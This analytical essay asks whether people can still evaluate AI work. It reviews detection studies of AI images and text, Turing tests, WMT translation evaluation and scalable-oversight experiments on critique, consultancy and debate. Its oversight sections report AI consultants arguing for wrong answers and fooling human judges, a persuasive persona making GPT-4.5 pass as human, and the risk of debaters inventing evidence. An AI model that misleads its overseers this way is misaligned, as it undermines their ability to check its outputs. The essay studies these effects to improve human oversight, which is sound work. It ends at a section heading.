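Open-source projects provide a partial comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, since early 2024, people have consistently reviewed about 80% of changes with no traceable AI use. Reviewers there had kept reviewing, at least for work that seemed to come from people.

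At the company, software also took over much of the checking. The share of changes reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%, so a steady revert share reflects the work of both people and tools. If the tools caught the faults that tired reviewers missed, the company may be no worse off, but the revert figures would not show any decline in human checking.

He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of one model generation from those of another, even with 28 months of data. They tested whether developers' output jumped after three releases of Anthropic's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. As a check, they added an imaginary release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so a release on any date in that period would have appeared to increase output. Measuring review quality would pose the same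 problem, because the models, the workload and the checking tools all changed together.

The company could learn more by drawing a random sample of approved changes each year and paying experts to examine them without a time limit. If the experts found serious faults in 20 out of 500, about 4% of all approved changes would have such faults, give or take 1.7 points. To measure the reviewers' performance, the company would also need to know how many serious faults the reviewers had caught, because a low share could mean either careful reviewers or careful authors.

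## Repeated studies of telling AI work from human work

Telling AI work from human work, or detection for short, is the easiest judgment for researchers to follow from one generation of models to the next, because whoever puts the test together already knows the right answers, such as whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. By contrast, a company has to pay experts to look again if it wants to know how many faults its reviewers missed.

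Researchers will also still know which pictures are AI-made as models improve, whereas experts can't supply the ground truth for a task once a model has surpassed them. Detection takes seconds, needs no specialist knowledge and works on saved pictures from generators that companies have withdrawn. The real photographs need more care, since a picture taken from the internet today may be AI-made. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, drew real photographs from a collection published in 2021. This will work less well over time, because clothes and camera quality will increasingly reveal which photographs are old and therefore real.

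### From 71% to 54%

The clearest comparison of model generations comes from Epoch AI, where Das reports that US adults recognised about 71% of early Midjourney images as AI-generated but only 54% of images from models released since 2025.

The interpretation of the 17-point drop depends on who judged which images, and when. If one group judged all the images in the same few weeks, the whole drop must come from the images. If people judged each generation of images soon after its release, the images could have become harder to judge by more than 17 points, with people's growing experience offsetting part of the increase.

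The 54% is also hard to interpret without the share of real photographs that people wrongly called AI. Their d′ was 0.1 if that share was 50%, and 0.94 if it was 20%.

Högemann, Betke and Thomas, in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, used one group of judges for several generators. Their 104 participants classified 50 pictures of landscapes, architecture and interiors, half of them real and half from five image models. According to *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), detection rates were substantially lower for the more advanced models. A change in the judges can't explain the difference, but the choice of pictures might, because the 25 AI pictures average only five per model. If detection rates for one model's pictures have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average over five pictures has a standard error of about 5 points, however many people take part.

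The survey company Conjointly has run a similar test three times, in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. Conjointly's *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?* reports that people in the second wave recognised 51% of the real photographs and 48% of the AI images, both lower than the year before. Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* describes the third wave, which showed 301 new participants, all US adults, a new set of six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Davenport (2025), announcing the results for the company, wrote that people's ability had declined to chance levels, but the company's own figures show that it was already there in 2024. Once people are guessing, repeating the test can't show whether the generators have improved further.

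### Results that disagree

Other studies have found averages from 49% to 85%. *Human vs. AI* (2024) cites two earlier experiments, with about 50 real and 50 AI-made items each, in which people averaged 49% and 61%. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) found that people recognised 66.9% of real photographs but mistook 44.2% of AI images for real ones.

Microsoft ran a much larger test as an online quiz. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. Pavão's 165 participants averaged 54% on a set of 120 difficult images. But in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that 1,664 adults tested between August 2025 and January 2026 averaged 85%. The 210 portraits were divided equally among real photographs, ChatGPT-4o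 images and images from Google's Imagen 3.

Some of these studies give separate results for real and AI images, so we can compare discrimination (d′) as well as accuracy. The d′ values below are rough because they come from group averages.

| Study | AI images | AI images flagged | Real photographs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | 2023 or earlier | 55.8% | 33.1% | 0.6 |
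| Conjointly, second wave | 2024 or earlier | 48% | 49% | 0.0 |
| Roca and colleagues | Several generators | 63% | about 40% | 0.6 |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7, the most realistic results | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.2 |
| Kim and Kim | Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.1 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. The standard error of Pavão's average is about 1 point, and Microsoft's would be smaller.

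### Which images people see

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, reasoning that people who post AI pictures online do the same. Even within this set, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image received about 39 judgments, so if all the images had been equally difficult, chance would have produced a range of only roughly 34% to 74%. Some images were therefore much harder than others, and a researcher could change the average accuracy substantially by choosing different ones.

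Two studies of faces show how much the choice of images may affect results. Kim and Kim's participants did very well, but in a study described in ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), people with average face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance. That study excluded faces with obvious visual flaws.

The subject of the picture also affects accuracy. Roca and colleagues found that people were most accurate with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. That may explain some of the gap between scores on the quiz and scores on Kim and Kim's portraits, but it doesn't explain the low scores in Pavão's study, which also used pictures of individual men and women.

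Images from newer generators aren't always harder to detect. The Microsoft quiz included images from generative adversarial networks, a technique older than the diffusion models behind most current generators. Players misidentified these older images most often, 55% of the time, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). The researchers warned against attributing this result to the technique itself, because the look of a generator's images depends on its training data. A trend in detection rates by release date can therefore reflect differences in style and subject as well as technical progress.

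### How people see them, and who they are

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people on 599 images for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. Accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of flaws in the image, how long people saw it and whether humans had selected it. On average, people judged about five out of six images correctly, according to Kellogg Insight.

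Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their quick decisions were close to random. Those who took longer did better, though they may have been more careful in general. Kim and Kim gave participants four practice images with the answers, which may have helped them. Participants on computers scored 3.65 points higher than those on phones.

The format of the question can also change the score. In a survey reported in DIYPhotography's *Most Americans Aren’t Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows*, people who saw a real and an AI image side by side were right 71.63% of the time. Under the usual signal-detection assumptions, that corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.81. People with the same sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would get about 66% of single images right. A study that switched from pairs to single images would therefore record a fall of about 6 points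 even if neither the judges nor the generators had changed.

Accuracy also depends on what share of the images are real. Microsoft's collection included 350 real photographs and 700 images from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, according to PC Gamer. If the quiz drew images from it at random, a player who called everything AI would have scored at least 67% and beaten the average player.

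Accuracy in the portrait study varied widely with the judges' age. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports average accuracies of 88.5% for people in their 20s, 87.7% for their 30s, 80.5% for their 40s, 71.8% for their 50s and 65.9% for their 60s. If one wave tested only people in their 20s and the next tested equal numbers from all five groups, average accuracy would fall from 88.5% to 78.9% without any change in people's ability.

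Kim and colleagues suggest that scores may also be high because people are learning what AI images look like, though their data can't test this. People have more opportunity to learn, since the number of deepfakes online grew by roughly 900% a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Yildirim. In Kim and Kim's study, people who said they encountered AI more often were somewhat more accurate, but age could explain this, since younger people may both see more AI images and be better at this kind of task. Training experiments do show that such learning is possible.

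### Why these results do not make a trend

These studies used different images, participants and procedures, so the apparent trend depends on which results are compared. Epoch AI's 71% for early Midjourney images, Microsoft's 62% and Pavão's 54% look like a steady decline. The 49% cited in *Human vs. AI*, Microsoft's 62% and Kim and Kim's 85% look like a steady improvement.

Researchers could separate these causes by using some of the same images in each study, to serve as anchor items. Suppose a new group of people judged both Pavão's images and Kim and Kim's under the same conditions. If they scored about 54% on one set and 85% on the other, the images would explain the gap. If they scored 70% on both, the gap would have to come from the original participants or test conditions. Both Pavão and Kamali et al. have published their image sets, so researchers could also give the same images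 to new judges years later.

AI images still differ from photographs in ways that people miss but could perhaps learn to see. PC Gamer reports that Microsoft's detection software recognised at least 95% of the AI images in the quiz. On Kim and Kim's portraits, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, with a d′ of 3.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.4 for people in their 20s.

### Text and the Turing test

Accuracy starts lower in the text studies. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked people without special training to tell human stories, news articles and recipes from machine-written ones. Participants were right about 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with its successor, GPT-3. Short training raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at most. A later study by Frank and colleagues covered text, images and audio in several countries. *Can You Trust What You See?* reports that people often performed at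 or below chance and rated the AI material as more likely to be human. The frequent chatbot users whom Russell and colleagues tested are a clear exception.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have repeatedly run the Turing test, in which people chat by text and then decide whether they were talking to a human. In their first study, judges mistook the best version of GPT-4 for a human in about 50% of conversations. The figure was 54% in a 2024 study and 73% for GPT-4.5 in 2025.

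These figures don't all measure the same thing. In the first two studies, judges talked to one partner at a time and could call everybody human. They recognised real people as human about two thirds of the time. In the 2025 study, each judge talked to a person and a machine and had to choose which was human, so judges guessing at random would have chosen the machine 50% of the time.

Signal detection theory allows a rough comparison. The d′ for the best AI system was about 0.4 in the first study, 0.3 in the second and −0.9 in the third. A negative value means that judges took the machine's manner as the more human one. All three studies also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which provides a crude reference point. Its d′ was about 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0, so changes in the judges and the procedure probably account for only a small part of the fall. But a single system that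 is very easy to identify can't show whether judges' ability to notice subtler signs had changed.

The model's instructions affected the results at least as much as its generation did. GPT-4.5 reached 73% when it was instructed to play a young, introverted person who used slang. When it lacked this persona, judges chose it as the human only 36% of the time, a d′ of about 0.5. A series of Turing tests that changed the instructions between models could therefore show a large trend even if the models were equally capable.

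### Whether detection measures evaluation ability

Detecting AI work can involve the same skill as finding mistakes. Kamali and colleagues divide the flaws in AI images into five kinds: impossible anatomy, objects that couldn't work, violations of physics, scenes that are unlikely in a given culture, and stylistic signs such as shiny or plastic textures. Someone who notices that a shadow doesn't match the object casting it has found an error as well as a sign of AI. Noticing similar errors could help a person check a technical drawing.

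For some purposes, the origin of a work matters most. A generated photograph of a crime is false evidence in court even if every detail is plausible. Mistaking a real photograph for a generated one is also harmful. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who wrongly claimed that a genuine photograph of an opponent was AI-made.

As AI writing becomes harder to recognize, its errors can also become harder to catch in ordinary work. Suppose 80% of an early model's wrong answers sound machine-written, compared with 20% of its right ones. A hurried judge who rejects every answer that sounds machine-written catches 80% of the errors. If 20% of a later model's answers sound machine-written, whether right or wrong, the same judge catches only 20% of the errors and rejects right answers just as often, so the judge's d′ falls from 1.68 to zero. A judge who looks up the facts would be unaffected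 by this change.

The second judge shows why a fall in detection is weak evidence about evaluation ability in general. GPT-4.5's persona made it harder to identify, but slang doesn't make an answer more accurate. A stiffly worded explanation of a tax rule can be recognisably artificial and still correct, while an answer that sounds entirely human can give the wrong drug dose.

People can also detect AI work without finding any errors. In Kim and Kim's study, phone users who said they relied on texture were 4.0 points more accurate than others, after adjustment for age, sex and other strategies. The difference was 2.4 points for those who looked for a painting-like appearance and 1.9 for those who relied on intuition. These are mostly judgments of style, so a person could score 85% on the portraits and still miss a misplaced artery in a medical illustration.

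Even when people do rely on errors, a falling score can mean that there are fewer errors to find. An expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* says that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws have largely disappeared. A judge who spotted bad hands in 2023 may still be just as good at it, but score lower because few images now have them.

An experiment could measure how much judges depend on signs of AI authorship when they check for errors. Researchers could reword half of a set of wrong AI answers to sound human, without changing their content, and ask people whether each answer is correct. If judges caught 60% of the errors in the unchanged answers and 40% in the reworded ones, the human style would have lowered their detection rate by 20 percentage points. The test would also need correct answers in both styles, to check whether the human style made judges worse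 at finding errors or just more willing to accept any answer.

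## Machine translation: a long record of yearly human evaluation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared translation systems every year since 2006, with people judging the translations each time. It offers about twenty years of human verdicts from a single series, whereas studies of detection come from many separate teams. The organisers choose new texts every year so that systems are less likely to have seen them in training. The systems and judges also change, and WMT has repeatedly changed how the judges score.

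### From ranking to scores

In most of the early campaigns, judges ranked up to five translations of the same sentence from best to worst. These rankings show only how a system compared with the others evaluated that year. If every system had improved by the same amount between 2010 and 2014, the rankings would have looked the same in both years.

In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) tried to measure the progress that rankings don't show. In a single experiment, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, scored translations from leading 2007 and 2012 systems one at a time, from 0 to 100. Scores rose by about 10 points on average across seven European language pairs, with the largest gain in Czech to English.

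The stored translations worked much like anchor items, because the same people scored the unchanged 2007 output and the newer output. But the experiment measured the systems, and testing whether people had become better at judging would also require verdicts from 2007 on the same translations, collected by the same method. The newer systems would also look worse than they were if the 2012 texts were harder to translate than the 2007 texts.

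WMT made this 0–100 scoring, called direct assessment, its main method in 2017. To correct for some judges being harsher than others, analysts subtracted each judge's average from that judge's scores and divided by the standard deviation. This also removes any improvement shared by all systems. Suppose a judge gives three systems 60, 70 and 80 one year, and 70, 80 and 90 the next because all three have improved. The adjusted scores are −1, 0 and 1 in both years. The unadjusted scores rise, but they could also rise because the judges were more lenient.

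### The claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100. The team defined parity as no significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations.

Under that definition, noisy judging helps the machine. Suppose human translations are 4 points better on average, and the difference between two scores for the same sentence has a standard deviation of 20. A study with about 200 pairs of scores has an 80% chance of detecting the lead. If the system improves and the lead shrinks to 2 points, the study needs about 800 pairs for the same chance. A study of fixed size can therefore stop finding a difference even though its judges are as good as before. Collecting more scores also won't help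 if the judges can't detect the errors from the material they are given.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested this later in 2018 by asking professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with human translations. When the translators judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, which was not a significant difference. With whole documents, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%. Some errors only show up across sentences, such as a name that the system translates in two ways. On fluency, the translators preferred the human translations even when they saw single sentences.

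Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English, which made them easier for a machine to translate back. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's, and professional translators saw a wider gap than non-professionals did. WMT now starts from texts originally written in the source language, a practice that Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) call crucial in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*.

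In the dispute over Microsoft's translations, the verdict changed because later evaluations of the same translations used different judges, showed the judges more of the text, or left out the easy half of the test set.

### Marking the errors

In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators judge WMT's 2020 translations again, with the whole document in view. The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking every error and giving it a category and severity. A major error typically adds 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so lower scores are better. From English into German, three human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 points per passage, while the best machine system averaged 2.02. WMT's crowd workers had ranked some machine systems above two of those three human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better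 than the crowd workers did.

The gap between the weakest human translation and the best system was 0.61 points, or about three minor errors in every five passages. A crowd worker who reads quickly and then moves a slider could easily miss a difference that small.

MQM is slow, so in 2024 WMT switched to a simpler version called error span annotation (ESA). Judges mark each error as major or minor without categorizing it, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Only this score counts towards the ranking. Kocmi and colleagues expect these scores to be more reliable than direct assessment, because judges score each passage just after marking its errors. For the same reason, an 80 in 2024 probably doesn't mean the same as an 80 in 2019.

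Even careful judges mark different errors in the same translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared rounds of human MQM judgments on WMT's 2023 data. The marked errors overlapped by at most 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement, so roughly half of the errors marked in one round were missing from the other.

### The same translations judged again

By 2024 WMT's judges were struggling to separate the best systems. Either people could no longer tell such good translations apart, or the method had become too coarse to capture the differences. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had two new groups judge 497 passages from WMT's 2024 English–Russian data, each translated by seven systems and one human. One group, in-house judges who were native Russian speakers with advanced English, used ESA. The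 other, professional translators, used a new method called RATE, which has five levels of error severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

| | WMT's judges | In-house judges | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | ESA | ESA | RATE |
| Median time per translated passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Gap between first and seventh place | 4.9 points | 8.0 points | 9.6 points |
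| Groups that differ significantly | 2 | 6 | 7 |

WMT's scores put seven of the eight translations into one group. Its full data set separates only one more group, so the small sample isn't the main reason for this. The in-house judges also used ESA and found six groups, so ESA itself can't be the main reason either. But they took about four times as long and had extra examples of major and minor errors, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from time, skill or instructions. Their average for each system changed by no more than about one point when two more judges scored every passage.

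Finding more groups doesn't prove that the order is right, since the judges may share a bias. The professionals marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house judges had marked, so the two sets of judges partly disagreed about what counts as an error. Popov and colleagues report that the professionals found 90% of the errors WMT's judges had marked, but they counted every passage in which WMT's judges marked nothing as complete overlap, so the true share must be lower. Most of the team work at Yandex, which had a system in the comparison, but that system came fourth or fifth with all three sets of judges.

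I think people could still tell these systems apart, but WMT's hurried procedure no longer let them do so. At the median times, judging all 3,976 translated passages takes about 38 hours at WMT's pace and 418 hours at the professionals'. If each generation of systems needs more minutes per passage, judges might stay as accurate but fall behind because the work takes longer.

Whether the systems reached parity also depends on the criterion. The professionals gave the human translation 80.8 for accuracy, below two of the systems, but 87.1 for fluency, above the best system's 84.1. ESA's slider labels mostly describe how much of the meaning is preserved, so a campaign that uses them will tend to favour machines.

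### Agreement and significance in 2025

If judges were losing the ability to evaluate translations, they should agree less with one another. In 2025 WMT gave all the judges for a language pair the same control task, which makes it possible to measure agreement directly. These are some of the results for translation from English:

| Into | Highest and lowest average score | Correlation between judges |
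|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 and 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 and 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Estonian | 83.1 and 32.4 | 0.53 |
| Russian | 83.4 and 56.2 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 88.4 and 70.5 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 9.8 and 0.5 | 0.17 |

It would be wrong to conclude that the Arabic judges were four times as good as the Chinese ones. If two judges' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores is

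r = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance in the translations' true quality and E is the variance of a judge's errors. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of 30, the correlation is 900/(900 + 225), or 0.80. If better systems reduce that spread to 8 points, the same judges have a correlation of only 0.22.

The 2025 figures fit this explanation well. Across the twelve language pairs with an agreement figure, agreement correlates at about 0.8 with the gap between the highest and lowest average scores. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the judges' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement. Maasai fits too, because all its translations were so bad that they differed little in quality. The clearest exception is Ukrainian, which had an agreement of 0.64 despite a gap of only 10.5 points, but only two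 people judged it. As with GDPval's experts, agreement can therefore fall while judges stay just as good, in this case because the systems become closer in quality.

In 2025, human judges still rated the top translation significantly better than all the others in 12 of the 16 language pairs they judged. In five of those 12, the top translation was human. But a statistically significant difference can be tiny. From English into Chinese, the top two systems averaged 88.4 and 88.2. The test separated them because it compares the two systems passage by passage and uses the ranks of the differences, not just their average.

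These results don't show that judges had improved since 2024. WMT used a model that predicts translation difficulty to choose harder documents, then gave judges the half on which the systems' translations differed most. Both choices make systems easier to separate than they would be on ordinary texts. WMT also changed how it calculates rank ranges, so the number of distinct groups can't be compared with the previous year's.

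### Side-by-side judging in 2026

WMT (2026) announced that its 2026 judges would see several translations together, as they had in the years of ranking, but would score each one separately. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this with professional translators on ten English–Japanese translations, one by a human. Showing three at a time instead of one cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. The average difference between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points.

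Showing three translations side by side instead of one made the ranking hardly more stable. Zouhar and colleagues repeatedly ranked the translations using part of the data and compared the result with the full ranking. The average correlation was 0.80 with one translation on the screen and 0.81 with three. Their stability figures were also nearly the same for standard ESA (0.964) and for a version with new instructions and a more detailed scale (0.962), although they say the new version made rankings more stable. Side-by-side judging clearly saves time, but there is little evidence that it helps people find the better system.

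The number of translations judges see at once changes the scores. The ten translations averaged 72.9 when shown one at a time, 79.7 when shown two at a time and 76.9 when shown three at a time. A campaign that switched from one to three would record a 4-point improvement even if the translations stayed the same, which is two fifths of the improvement Graham and colleagues found over five years. The human translation also rose from fifth place to third.

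Other changes in 2026 affect comparisons. A system now loses marks for ignoring an instruction, such as a request for a formal tone. The new scale describes how natural a translation sounds and how much proofreading it needs, as well as how much of the meaning it keeps. This could favour human translators, who were more fluent in the Russian study.

Human translators came first in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026) recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from WMT's published data, which include 102,060 judged items. It also compared human translations made from scratch with the team's own entry, a selection of the best-looking machine output. On the same 1,363 passages, the human translations averaged 83.7 and the machine selection 78.0, with a 95% confidence interval for the gap of 4.5 to 7.0 points. The gap was similar among judges who scored both, so differences in how harshly judges score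 can't explain it.

Places lower in the table depend on how analysts average the scores. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. The results differ because each spoken recording was a single passage, while a software document could contain up to 37. For the team's own entry, recordings made up 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents. A change in the averaging rule between two years could therefore move a system several places even if its translations and the judges' scores stayed the same.

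The human lead in 2026 also doesn't mean that machines have got worse since 2025, when human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The 2026 data include human translations for just six pairs. People judged four of those pairs in 2025, and human translators won three of them outright. To separate real change from the effects of the new method and the choice of languages, WMT could have its current judges rescore some of the 2025 translations.

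## Judges who are helped by AI

WMT's scores changed when judges saw three translations at a time instead of one. An AI assistant can influence judges far more than a new screen layout, and companies replace their assistants often. A judge with an assistant is in effect a new measuring instrument each time the assistant changes. If assisted reviewers catch more errors this year than last year, their own ability may have improved, or it may have declined while the assistant improved.

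### Three conditions on the same items

Researchers can separate these causes by having comparable judges evaluate the same items under three conditions: without AI, with a fixed old assistant, and with the current assistant. No judge should see an item twice, because they might remember what an assistant said about it. Here are invented percentages of correct verdicts on a fixed set of items, half of them good and half bad:

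| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 66% |
| 2026 assistant | 78% | 76% |
| Current assistant | 78% | 85% |

The top row shows that judges have become 4 points worse at working alone, but a study with only the bottom row would report that they had improved by 7 points. The old assistant now adds 10 points instead of 8, perhaps because people have learned to use it or because weaker judges have more to gain from it. The new assistant adds another 9 points, which more than offsets the decline.

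It also helps to record how often each assistant is right by itself. If the 2028 assistant is right on 90% of the items, judges who score 85% with its help would score higher if they always accepted its verdicts.

The fixed assistant should have published weights, so that researchers can keep using it. Alternatively, they can save an assistant's comments on each item and show judges the same comments in every wave, but this doesn't work if judges need to ask the assistant questions.

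### Help that stopped helping

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, shows why every wave needs unaided judges. Its raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. A fact-checking AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while unaided raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, and people did better.

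The researchers tried nine kinds of AI help on these difficult sentences. Only showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy overall. When the AI's verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy hardly changed (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

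In a later wave, unaided raters from the same pool averaged 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced the odds of a correct rating by about 27%. The researchers think the raters had improved with practice, although weaker raters may also have left the pool. Without an unaided group in the later wave, the researchers could easily have credited the assistant with the raters' own improvement.

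### Critique, consultancy and debate

Research on scalable oversight has concentrated on a few kinds of help. One is critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in an output and the judge decides which are real. OpenAI's CriticGPT pointed out flaws better than individual people did, but *Human-AI Complementarity* notes that people working with it did no better than the AI alone.

In consultancy, a single expert, usually an AI model, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the expert an answer, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot.

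In debate, two experts defend opposite answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the judge. Debate should work if refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weak AI models as judges. The judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the stronger model had chosen the right answer, but much worse when it had chosen the wrong one.

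The method that scores best can therefore depend on how accurate the model is. Suppose judges in an open consultancy accept 95% of right answers and reject 20% of wrong ones, while judges in a debate accept 90% and reject 60%. With a 75% accurate model, the debate judges score 82.5% and the consultancy judges 76%. With a 95% accurate model, the debate judges score 88.5% and the consultancy judges 91%, although the debate judges catch three times as many errors.

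### Questioning the assistant or deferring to it

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable assistant just by talking to it. Participants answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU test and questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
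|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These results come from only four people per task. In each group, Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who had done far better alone than the others and better than the model, because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it.

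*Confirmation Bias* reanalysed the conversations and found that people who answered an exam question correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for people who answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. The reading task showed no such link. The exam result is consistent with people deferring to the model on questions they couldn't answer, but it is weak evidence, because people probably also ask more about harder questions.

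The scores are consistent with people deferring to the model on the exam questions. These had four options, so people who scored 57.2% alone probably knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had accepted the model's answers to the questions they didn't know, they would have scored about 76%, almost exactly their actual score with the model. The same calculation gives 72% for the reading task, where their actual score was 77%. People could ask the model for quotations on that task and check them against the story, which may explain the higher score. Both estimates assume that the model is equally accurate on questions people know and questions they don't, and that it answers as well in conversation as it does alone.

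### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Two new experiments in *Confirmation Bias* used harder questions with two possible answers. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Others also saw the model's arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

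In the main study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. People with the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer.

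After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Becoming more confident for that reason can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose people find a contradiction when they research 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident should rise to 80% after finding no contradiction and drop to 33% after finding one. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should then fall to about 66%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing, or missed contradictions they thought they would have found.

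The guidance was also poor. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would help a non-expert reach the right answer. The researchers stress that their null results apply to simple methods, two-option questions and judges without specialist knowledge, and are weak evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general. They didn't test debates with several rounds. They also designed the study to detect an improvement of about 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

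### Debates with human judges

Early debate experiments gave the experts a story that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human experts, most of them student debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single expert argues for one answer. With GPT-4 as the expert, the figures were 78% and 80%, which was not a significant difference. When consultants defended a wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled the judge 13% of the time and humans did so 40% of the time. Consultancy is therefore likely to become more dangerous as AI models get better at arguing.

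In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between AI models, 78% after consultancies and 60% with only the question. The debaters could show the judge quotations that software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent another plot.

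People judging AI debates scored 78% in 2023 and 88% in 2024. The questions came from the same collection, but the models, judges and rules differed, so the rise does not establish a trend in people's ability to judge these debates.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who already had opinions, unlike the judges of these stories. It asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancies lowered it slightly, to 60.0%. People with mainstream views did worst in consultancies, where their accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%.

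The newest experiment provides weaker evidence than its headline result suggests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people in five conditions on little-known scientific and technological developments. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and they had no hidden text to quote from. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies.

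The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing after the debate would have produced about half of the rise. With roughly 90 judges in that group, the 95% confidence interval for its final accuracy is about 47% to 68%. The debates may have corrected some false beliefs, but the study doesn't show that they made people reliable judges. Confidence was somewhat informative, though. Across the single-judge and group debates, people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

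### Success against the capability gap

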